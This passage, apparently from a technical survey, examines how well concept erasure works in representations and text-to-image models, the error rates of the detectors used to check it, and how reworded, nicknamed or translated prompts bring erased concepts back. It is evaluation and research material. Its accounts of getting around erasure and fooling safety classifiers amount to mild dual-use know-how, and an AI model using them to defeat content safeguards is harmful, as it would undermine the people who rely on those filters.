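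One direction of the proof is short. Under a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average. If both groups have the same average, the predictor gives the same output at both, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well.

To make the averages equal, the method applies this formula to each representation $x$:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

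The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part that varies with the concept, which is a single direction for a yes-or-no concept. $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. This edit changes the data least, in mean squared terms, of all the linear edits (allowing for a constant shift) that achieve guardedness. It also needs no adversary, so the result doesn't depend on how well one was trained.

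LEACE leaves all of Anna's and Ben's pictures unchanged because the two painters' averages are already equal. Its guarantee against linear classifiers holds, but anyone can still identify the painter by multiplying the signs.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the linear guarantee strictly applies only to the data used to calculate the formula. A linear classifier fitted to the same data would perform at chance by construction, so its failure would not be evidence about new data.

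*LEACE* defends the linear approach by arguing that networks often encode features along straight directions. It also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the formula at every layer of a network in turn. This could help with the two painters. If one layer passes on $a$ and $b$ and the next calculates their product, the painters' averages differ in that next layer, and applying the formula there removes the difference. Someone with access to the earlier layer could still multiply the signs.

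Steering a generative model means changing its activations along a direction that represents a concept while it generates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. Under those conditions, steering has the same guarantee as LEACE, that no linear classifier can detect the concept in those activations. The later layers of an image generator are not linear, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the finished picture.

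### Why kernel erasure doesn't cover every classifier

The next step is to guard against nonlinear classifiers too. One way is to use kernel methods, which run a linear predictor on a longer list of features calculated from the original ones, such as the product of each pair. For Anna and Ben, the list would be $a$, $b$ and $ab$. If an eraser equalises the averages of everything on the list, no predictor that is linear in the list can beat a constant guess under a convex loss.

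But the protection covers only what is on the list. Suppose the painters' styles also depend on canvas size, a third sign $d$, and the product $abd$ is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. Each sign on its own and every product of two signs now averages 0 for both painters. An eraser that works with pairs would therefore change nothing, but a classifier that multiplies all three signs would always identify the painter correctly. The same construction works for any number of signs, so protection against one kernel's predictors does not necessarily extend to another kernel or to a neural network.

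The edited list is also difficult to turn back into a representation. An eraser can set the feature $ab$ to 0 for every picture, but $a$ and $b$ are still +1 or −1, so their actual product is never 0. A later layer that receives $a$ and $b$ can recalculate it.

To hide the painter from every classifier, the eraser has to change the signs themselves. It could replace $b$ with the result of a coin toss. The picture would then reveal nothing about the painter, but also nothing about the original brushstroke. Any other edit that hides the painter would also lose at least one bit, because the two signs carry two bits of information and a version that reveals nothing about their product can keep at most one.

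### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether training a network to defeat an adversary really removes demographic information. They trained networks to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier project that predicted them from the writer's location and vocabulary, so they are really labels of dialect. Each attribute had two balanced values, so guessing would be right half the time.

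Each network had an encoder, which turned a tweet into a representation, and a small classifier for the task. Every update trained an adversary to predict the attribute from the same representation and changed the encoder to make that prediction fail.

In the version that predicted sentiment and hid race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there; after 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a post-hoc classifier, a new one used to detect the attribute after erasure. It had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

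The other combinations gave similar results. In each of them, the adversary was at around 50% by the end of training.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Recovered with no adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable signal for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the signal for gender, measured as accuracy above the 50% that guessing would achieve. This difference did not show in the adversary's own score.

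The adversary and the post-hoc classifier had the same design, so a limited class of functions can't explain the gap. The distance formula uses the best function in the class, whereas an adversary is only one function, and it must adjust to an encoder that changes at every update. The 49.0% shows that this adversary had failed at that moment. The post-hoc classifier, trained on a fixed encoder, showed that a better function was available.

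Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether adversarial training had removed the information only from the encodings of tweets in the training set. If so, a post-hoc classifier should fail on those tweets. They trained new classifiers on 90% of the training set and tested them on the remaining 10%, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. The encodings still contained the information, even for tweets on which the adversary had trained.

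An accuracy of 56% is too low to be much use for identifying any one author, but it is an average, and accuracy was much higher on some tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race and sentiment experiment ten times, with a new post-hoc classifier each time. At least nine of the ten classifiers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. The reliably classified tweets tended to contain rarer words than the tweets that split the classifiers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to remove the demographic information they carry. If the same is true of image generators, unusual forms of a concept would be the most likely to survive unlearning, and a test with typical prompts would be unlikely to produce them.

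Enlarging the adversary did not reliably reduce the leak. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which reduced the leak for gender and, at some sizes, for age, but not for race in the sentiment task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, the larger adversaries did worse. The post-hoc classifier recovered race in 60.6% of cases after training with the standard adversary, and in 63.8% to 69.4% after training with larger ones. Using several adversaries at once helped in some cases but never removed the leak completely.

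Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in biology. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, they predicted the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted a representation that didn't reveal the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring equipment or the source dataset. To keep the adversary that predicted these attributes strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's error rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes.

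Paul and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the finished representation. It still recovered considerably more information about the attributes than the same classifier trained on shuffled labels, even though it was much simpler than the adversary that had failed. Recovery mostly decreased as they gave the adversarial part of the training more weight, so the training did remove some information. They suggest that the adversary's limited capacity or a correlation between the attributes and age may explain why some remained.

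### Removing the wrong features

A classifier can miss a concept that is still there, and it can also succeed by using other features that merely tend to occur with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use these other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

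Common training methods tend to produce a classifier with a wide margin, a large gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a representation has one number for gender and one for profession. The gender number is positive for women and negative for men, so it identifies gender perfectly. The two people closest to the boundary are a woman at (1, 0.5) and a man at (−1, −0.5). Everyone else has a gender number of 3 or −3, with profession numbers of 0.5 and −0.5 equally common in both groups.

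A classifier that uses only the gender number has a margin of 1. If it also gives the profession number half as much weight, the margin grows to about 1.12. Training for the widest margin therefore produces the mixed classifier, although it is no more accurate. The correlation between profession and gender at the two hardest examples is enough to cause this.

The damage comes when a method uses the classifier to decide what to remove. Null-space projection trains a linear classifier for the concept and then deletes the direction that the classifier uses. Suppose a woman is at (3, 0.5) and a man is at (−3, 0.5), where the second number represents profession. After the deletion, her profession number is −0.8 and his is 1.6. A profession classifier that uses the sign of this number gave them the same label before the deletion and now separates them by gender, so the method has introduced the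 bias it was meant to remove.

Kumar and colleagues show that further rounds of projection keep shrinking the representation, which may eventually contain no information. In their experiments on text and synthetic data, projection removed more of the features needed for the main task as that task became more correlated with the concept, and the main classifier eventually did no better than chance.

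They find a different failure in adversarial training. In one of their illustrations, the encoder compresses gender and profession into a single number. It can use profession alone or mix in some gender. Either way, the adversary, a gender classifier, is right half the time and the profession classifier is always right. But the mixture gives the profession classifier a wider margin, so training leads the encoder to mix in gender.

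These proofs assume a linear setting and features that are already separated. This makes the example simpler than a real network, but also makes the classifier's task easier. Kumar and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did.

A detector for Van Gogh's style might rely partly on wheat fields and night skies. Training an image generator against it could then remove wheat fields from the pictures and leave the brushwork. The detector's score would fall, and the generator would have lost a subject that the training was not meant to remove. The churches that lost their crosses after ESD show a similar pattern, although ESD uses no detector in training.

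### When the concept and the task overlap

Removing correlated features is sometimes unavoidable. He and colleagues studied representations of chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The representations can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which the hospitals may want to keep private. Chest tubes and the diagnosis are strongly associated in the data.

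A hospital might want the average representation to be the same for patients with and without a tube, both across all patients and among those who share a diagnosis. The second condition is meant to ensure that the representation adds nothing to what the diagnosis already suggests about the tube. He et al. prove that a representation can't meet both conditions if a linear classifier can still get any information about the diagnosis from it.

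The reason takes only a few steps. Let $m_1$ be the average representation of patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ that of patients without one. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without a tube. Suppose that the tube makes no difference to the average within either diagnosis. The difference that remains across all patients is then

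$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{tube}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{no tube}]=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

where $R$ is the representation. The shares differ because the tube and the diagnosis are associated. The left side can therefore be zero only if $m_1=m_0$, and then no linear predictor can do better on the diagnosis than a constant guess.

LEACE makes the left side zero. If it leaves any linear information about the diagnosis, the representations of patients with and without a tube must still differ within at least one diagnosis. He and colleagues found this in practice. On the erased representations, a classifier for chest tubes did worse overall than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, which would normally be reassuring, but it could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, and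 found this kind of leak in all four models.

An overall check can miss the leak because it compares patients across diagnoses as well as within them. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. The diagnosis alone would then give an AUROC of 0.80, meaning an 80% chance that a randomly chosen patient with a tube scores higher than one without, counting ties as half. An attack with an AUROC of 0.75 falls below that, but it may still be using information from the X-ray that the diagnosis doesn't provide.

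He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. With this version, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost on the diagnosis, and the leak within diagnoses stayed close to LEACE's, within a margin they had set in advance. However, someone can still use the diagnosis to guess who has a tube. The guarantee also still covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may recover more.

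Other erasers are designed to make the representation completely independent of the concept, which would defeat nonlinear classifiers too. But complete independence also means that, across all patients, the average representation is the same with and without the tube. These methods therefore also either lose the linear information about the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

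## How often the checking detectors are wrong

A detector can miss the concept in a picture that shows it, or report the concept in a picture that doesn't. Its sensitivity is the share of pictures with the concept that it flags, and its specificity is the share of pictures without the concept that it doesn't flag. Erasure papers often publish only the share of all pictures that the detector flags. If that share is 5%, the concept could be in 1% of the pictures or in 25%, depending on the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

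Both of the detector's error rates depend on the pictures it checks, and a model with an erased concept may generate pictures unlike any that researchers have tested the detector on.

### What a classifier trained on photographs misses

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training pictures. If those pictures are photographs, the features may be weak or missing in a painting or in an incomplete picture, such as ESD's churches without crosses, even though a person would still recognise the subject.

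George and colleagues argue against measuring forgetting with conventional classifiers because many are trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000 labels don't include Van Gogh's style, Brad Pitt or Pikachu. They add that generated pictures differ from photographs, with unnaturally smooth backgrounds or odd lighting. When they tried conventional classifiers on pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion, the labels were inconsistent and often wrong. Labels from the judge model Qwen2.5-VL matched their own inspection much better, but they give no error rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

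Researchers have also criticised the style classifier that comes with UnlearnCanvas. The benchmark's "Van Gogh" pictures differ from the painter's real work in colour, brushwork and composition, and the classifier did not generalise well to the historical style. It is better suited to a model first fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, which draws the benchmark's version of the style. With an ordinary Stable Diffusion model, it could report that a style had been erased when it had never recognised that style. Running the classifier on the unedited model first would reveal this problem.

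### Photographs and generated images compared

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, measured how much detectors of unsafe images depend on where the images come from. They searched a web collection and a gallery of AI-generated images with 158 keywords for unsafe content. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. This left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images.

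The table gives their F1 scores for sexual content. An F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and a perfect detector scores 1. NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded are small classifiers built on CLIP, while LLaVA and GPT-4V are judge models.

| Detector | Trained on | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
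| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | General data | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | General data | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two detectors trained on real images scored lower on generated images than on real ones, while the detector trained on generated images scored higher on them, so generated images aren't harder for every detector. F1 depends on how many unsafe images each source contains, so these scores don't translate directly into sensitivity and specificity.

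Many of the errors on generated images involved artistic nudity or grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, Qu and colleagues took real unsafe images that the classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each into an oil painting at six strengths, and split each into grids of three sizes. After removing versions whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids larger.

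The experiment is small but well designed, because it changes the style while keeping the subject the same. If an erasure removed photographic nudity but left painted nudity, NudeNet would probably make the erasure look more successful than it was. But some of the disagreement may be about definitions. Qu and colleagues count painted nudity as unsafe, though they call this an open question.

The benchmark also leaves out images that the labellers could not classify, such as blurry ones. These made up 2,031 of the 7,117 generated images and 755 of the 5,815 real ones. An erased model may produce more of these images, and the benchmark gives no error rates for them.

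Even the human labels are uncertain. Qu and colleagues' labellers had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *UnsafeBench* is also two years old. In a newer test, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and the Moderation API on 89.2%.

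The choice of detector matters, but a detector's rate of agreement with people doesn't show how many unsafe images it missed. If 41% of the images were unsafe, a detector that labeled every image safe would also agree with people 59% of the time.

### A classifier tested on generated objects

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) report separate error rates for the CLIP classifier they use to compare 13 erasure methods. The classifier assigns each picture the closest of 65 labels. They tested it on 100 pictures of each of five targets, all generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

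| Target | Pictures of the target recognised | False alarms among the other four targets |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 100 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Cat | 100 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Horse | 99 of 100 | 5 of 400 |
| Bear | 96 of 100 | 4 of 400 |
| Dog | 90 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| All five | 485 of 500 (97.0%) | 11 of 2,000 (0.55%) |

These are good results, although with only 100 pictures per target, the true sensitivity for dogs could be between about 82% and 95%. The test is also easier than checking whether a concept has been erased, because the pictures without horses showed dogs, cats, bears and castles. A model that has unlearned horses might draw a donkey, or an animal between a horse and a donkey.

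Classifier error may differ between erasure methods because the methods produce different pictures, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does not, since all the methods share the same classifier, labels and prompts. If one method left a few ordinary horses and another left the same number of distorted ones, the classifier would recognise the ordinary horses but might miss the distorted ones. The second method would then look better although it had erased no more.

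The test can also miss a concept because the list of labels includes "labrador", "beagle" and "puppy" as well as "dog". If an erased model draws a labrador for the prompt "dog" and the classifier chooses "labrador", the test counts the dog as erased. Such errors were rare in the reliability test, where 15 of the 500 pictures got the wrong label. The false alarms account for 11 of those, so at most four pictures got labels outside the five targets. These errors could be more common after an erasure that makes typical dogs rarer but leaves particular breeds.

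### How accurate are judge models?

Researchers can ask a judge model about any concept, so they don't need a fixed list of labels. For this reason, *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces NudeNet and Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of morally negative images, with Qwen3-VL-8B. This judge checks for ten kinds of content, including propaganda and intellectual property infringement, but gives one yes-or-no answer for all of them, which can't show whether a particular concept is gone.

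Broader coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. Moon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge that George and colleagues use, on labelled pictures. Its accuracy was 85.1% on Disney characters and 76.1% on artistic styles. InternVL2.5-8B was slightly less accurate on characters, at 83.2%, but more accurate on styles. George and colleagues use a simpler procedure, a yes-or-no question, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B could be more or less accurate when it judges TILDE.

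A single accuracy figure also combines misses, which make an erasure look better than it is, with false alarms, which make it look worse. In Qu and colleagues' results for hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and flagged 16.6% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but flagged 42.5% of harmless images. If 10% of the images in a new set were hateful, Q16 would flag about 22% of the set and GPT-4V about 47%. GPT-4V is an old model, and newer judges may do much better, but both error rates still need to be reported for them.

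The wording of the question also affects how well a judge model performs. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to classify images as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 score was 0.61. Adding their definitions raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to ignore its own definition raised it to 0.71. Two studies can therefore measure different things with the same judge if they word the question differently.

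### Where to set the threshold

Many detectors give each picture a score, and the researcher chooses a threshold above which a picture counts as showing the concept. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more pictures that do show the concept, especially in unusual forms, which tend to score lower.

In this hypothetical example, harmless pictures have an average CLIP similarity of 0.18, typical pictures of the concept 0.28, and unusual ones 0.21. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.025.

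| Threshold | Harmless pictures flagged | Typical forms flagged | Unusual forms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 99% | 34% |
| 0.24 | 0.8% | 95% | 12% |

A threshold of 0.24 detects 95% of typical pictures of the concept and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless pictures, but it misses 88% of the unusual forms. A researcher who tested only harmless and typical pictures would probably choose this threshold and would not see those misses. A threshold of 0.20 finds most of the unusual forms, but also flags a fifth of the harmless pictures.

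George and colleagues' rule for TILDE's training threshold is that 90 to 95% of harmless pictures should fall below it. This fixes the specificity but leaves the sensitivity unknown. They used 0.22 for characters, 0.21 for objects and 0.20 for styles. If the same threshold were used to test for the concept, it would flag 5 to 10% of pictures even if the concept had disappeared completely.

A classifier that chooses the closest label from a list has no fixed threshold, but the other labels have a similar effect. Adding "labrador" to the list can reduce the number of pictures labelled "dog" but cannot increase it.

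### Correcting the measured rate

If researchers know a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the share of pictures it flags. Suppose the concept appears in a share $\pi$ of the pictures. A detector with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ flags a share $s$ of those and a share $1-c$ of the rest. The total share flagged, $q$, is

$$q=s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the true rate:

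$$\pi=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur if no picture showed the concept. The denominator is the difference between the flagging rates for pictures with and without the concept. If the detector flags both kinds equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula can't be used.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of an erased model's pictures and has a specificity of 0.98. The true rate, meaning the share of all the pictures that contain the erased concept, is 3.4% if the detector's sensitivity is 0.9 and 7.9% if its sensitivity is 0.4. The next table shows the true rate for other combinations of sensitivity and specificity, always with 5% flagged.

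| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.96 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

Correcting for a weak detector also enlarges the sampling error. If the 5% comes from 1,000 independent pictures and the detector's specificity is 0.98, the 95% margin of error for the true rate is about 1.5 percentage points at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 3.6 points at 0.4. These margins assume that the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

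Correcting for the classifier's errors barely changes most of Wang and colleagues' results, if its error rates still hold after erasure. The classifier labelled 19.3% of ESD's pictures as the erased object, and the corrected figure is 19.4%. But if its sensitivity on those pictures were only 60%, the true rate would be about 32%.

When the measured rate is very low, the formula can give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible. For Concept Pinpoint Eraser, another of the 13 methods, the classifier found the target in two of 500 pictures, or 0.4%. That is less than the 0.55% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate is slightly below zero. With only two detections, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with complete erasure, but also with the classifier missing pictures of the concept.

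### When the detector finds nothing

Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 pictures that a model generated independently from a set of prompts. If the detector would flag a fraction $f$ of all the model's pictures for those prompts, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{1000}$. This probability falls to 5% when $f$ is about 0.3%, so we can say with 95% confidence that $f$ is no more than about 0.3%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of pictures.

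This is a limit on the share of pictures that the detector flags. To get a limit on the share that show the concept, divide by the detector's sensitivity, which is the fraction of those pictures it flags. The limit is then 0.33% for a sensitivity of 0.9, 0.75% for 0.4, and 6% for 0.05. If the detector misses every surviving form, there is no limit, because the model could draw the concept in every picture and the detector would still flag none.

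The sensitivity figure must describe how well the detector finds the concept in the edited model's pictures. Testing it on the unedited model's pictures doesn't show this, because the erasure may have removed exactly the forms the detector recognises best. Measuring it directly is difficult because researchers need enough surviving examples of the concept, and they can't rely on the detector to find them. Instead, they can have people inspect a random sample of the edited model's pictures. If the inspectors find no examples in 1,000 pictures, the 0.3% limit applies to every form that people would recognise.

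The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same prompt. George and colleagues' 160 test pictures for each concept, for example, come from only 20 prompts. In their detailed results for Pikachu, the judge found no Pikachu in any of the 160 pictures after TILDE's erasure. If those pictures were independent, this result would limit the flagging rate to about 1.9%. But if each prompt always or never produces a Pikachu that the judge recognises, there are only 20 independent observations, and up to 14% of similar prompts could still produce one.

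### Testing with the encoder used in training

An erasure method that trains against a detector can make that detector less sensitive to the pictures of the concept that the model still produces. Suppose a model draws 100 pictures of a concept, and a detector flags 90 of them and misses 10. Training then replaces 99% of the flagged pictures with harmless ones and leaves the missed ones unchanged. The concept now appears in 10.9 of every 100 pictures, but the detector flags only 0.9. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to about 8%, although the detector hasn't changed. A researcher who assumed the sensitivity was still 90%, with no false alarms, would estimate that the concept appears in 1% of pictures.

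In practice, training would probably also remove some of the pictures the detector misses, but it could create new ones that evade the detector. To fool classifiers, Qu and colleagues altered images by amounts too small to see. Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with real ones. An image generator trained against a classifier could learn to make similar changes without anyone intending it.

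TILDE uses the same CLIP model for its training penalty and for the CLIP scores in its evaluation, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt. George and colleagues say this keeps the training signal and the evaluation in the same embedding space. That makes the scores easier to compare, but they can't serve as an independent check on forgetting. TILDE's forgetting figures don't have this problem, because they come from the separate judge model.

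A second detector is not always an independent check on the first. Of the five conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, all but NudeNet use CLIP to extract image features. Two of those four could therefore respond similarly to the same unusual picture, even if their developers trained them on different examples.

The same issue can affect comparisons between methods. Wang and colleagues score all 13 methods in their comparison with CLIP, but one of them, TRUST, also uses a CLIP-based loss to choose which neurons to change. This might favour TRUST over methods that don't use CLIP in this way. Scoring the same pictures with a detector that doesn't use CLIP would test this.

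## Prompts that bring the concept back without its usual name

Most erasure tests use prompts that contain the concept's name, but people can ask for the same thing in many other ways.

| Kind of wording | Erased concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or nickname | Batman | "The Dark Knight" |
| Indirect description | Dog | "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" |
| Associated work | Van Gogh's style | "Starry Night" |
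| Subtype | Dog | "husky" |
| Combination with an attribute | Bird | "red bird" |
| Another language | Dog | "perro" |

These kinds overlap. For example, *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) treats "kitten" and "tabby" as synonyms of "cat", although a tabby is only one sort of cat.

### Why an edit to one name leaves other wordings working

Different wordings have different embeddings, but the cross-attention layers can turn them into much the same features in the picture. An edit tied to one name changes how the model handles that name's embedding and similar embeddings. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many erasure methods as redirecting the model only when the prompt contains text related to the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that because such edits depend on the prompt, a differently worded prompt with a similar meaning can bring the concept back.

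Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two numbers, and that a layer computes how doglike the picture will be by multiplying these numbers by the weights 1 and 0.5 and adding the results. The edit must reduce the total for "dog" to 0 while changing the weights as little as possible. The second number in the embedding of "dog" is 0, so the edit sets the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged.

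| Wording | Embedding | Dog feature before | Dog feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "husky" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 |
| A description without the name | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |

All three wordings originally produced the same feature. The edit removes it for "dog", weakens it for "husky" and has no effect on the description. For any weights $w$ and target embedding $c$, the smallest edit that brings the total to 0 is

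$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

The total for another embedding $c'$ then changes in proportion to $c\cdot c'$, which measures how much the two embeddings point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the total stays the same. Setting the second weight to 0 as well would handle all three wordings, but a real layer uses the same weights for many other words, so a broader edit would probably damage other concepts.

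Even a prompt that contains the erased name can partly escape the edit, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder adjusts each word's embedding to the words before it. For example, "bird" in "red bird" has a different embedding from "bird" alone.

### Synonyms and descriptions

Amara and colleagues erased ten objects with each of five methods and used CLIP to look for them in the resulting pictures. After ESD, CLIP found the object in 24.5% of pictures generated from its name and 50.5% of those generated from synonyms and paraphrases. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, lowered the rate for the name much further, to 8.7%, but CLIP still found the object in 39.1% of pictures from other wordings. The gap was smallest for Receler, another method that uses adversarial prompts, at 8.1% and 20%. For the unedited model, the rates were 86.5% and 90.2%, so the other wordings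 produced the object only slightly more often before erasure.

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) also tested full descriptions in *EMMA*, a benchmark accepted for CVPR 2026. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven categories of unsafe content. For each object, they asked ChatGPT for the ten best variants of the name, including synonyms, aliases and nicknames. They also had it describe the object in one sentence without the name or its variants, then add more detail, which produced five short and five long descriptions per concept. The instructions differed by domain. For example, a logo's description covered its shapes and colours.

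To check that the descriptions were clear, four native English speakers read 94 of them and chose the matching concept from five options. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, but for only 80% of the descriptions of artists' styles.

Wei and colleagues tested ESD, the anchor method, MACE, UCE and FMN. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, much as in the example above, and FMN pushes the attention scores for the concept towards zero. The researchers generated 30 images per prompt and used a separate classifier for each domain. They reported the share of images without the concept, which the table for objects converts to the share with it.

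| Method | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Anchor method | 83.5% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but its edited model still generated them for nearly 30% of long descriptions. The unedited model generated them for 76.8% of those descriptions, so about 38% of the original rate remained, compared with 1.5% for names. ESD left about half of the original rate for long descriptions. UCE was the least effective of the three methods on names but the most effective on descriptions, so a test that used only names would give the wrong ranking for descriptions.

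The anchor method and FMN hardly erased objects in this test, even when the prompt named them, so their results for descriptions are weak evidence about the effect of wording. Joining another word to the name, as in "cutecat", did not bring objects back after erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE.

ESD's 17.9% for variants is much lower than the 50.5% that Amara and colleagues found for synonyms and paraphrases, partly because many of ChatGPT's variants were poor prompts for the object. Even the unedited model drew the object for only 59.1% of the variants. Amara and colleagues had excluded concepts that the model struggled to draw from their study. The two studies also used different objects and detectors.

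The original rate matters even more in the other domains. The next table shows how often the classifiers found the concept in pictures generated from long descriptions.

| Domain | No erasure | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| Unsafe content | 39.4% | 29.3% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| Logos | 15.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Artists' styles | 10.9% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
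| Celebrities | 7.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The unedited model drew logos in only 16% of pictures. After each of the three methods was applied, logos still appeared at 66% to 73% of that original rate. Almost 90% of the pictures then had no logo, but mostly because the unedited model rarely drew one. Artists' styles appeared at 41% to 63% of their original rate, although these rates are so low that a few false positives from the classifier could account for much of what remains. Descriptions of celebrities are nearly useless as a test because the unedited model rarely drew the right person from them.

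The object classifier was also less reliable on pictures made after erasure. Wei and colleagues listed the objects in a sample of pictures by hand and measured how much the classifier's lists overlapped with theirs, where 1 means identical lists. The supplement to *EMMA* reports an overlap of 0.97 for the unedited model and an average of 0.68 for models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD. The prompts may explain some of the fall, because the unedited model's pictures all came from prompts that named the object, while the edited models' pictures came from both names and descriptions. The exact rates after erasure are therefore uncertain, but classifier errors alone could produce MACE's gap only if the classifier missed many more objects in pictures from names than in pictures from descriptions.

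Wei and colleagues left celebrities and artists out of the variant test because, they said, proper nouns lack synonyms. But *CRCE* (2025) lists "Queen Bey" as an alternative name for Beyoncé, and "Starry Night" can produce Van Gogh's style. *EMMA* therefore does not measure how often nicknames and famous works get around the erasure of a person or an artist.

Translating a prompt can also avoid the concept's usual name. Moon and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 prompts for each concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. With these prompts, their detector found the celebrity in 68.6% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 7.1% after erasure with ESD and 0.2% with MACE. Erasure carried over well, but the translated prompts probably still contained the celebrity's name, since names usually stay the same in these languages. A word that changes in translation,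 such as "dog", would be a harder test. For language models, *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible through others.

### Subtypes and combinations

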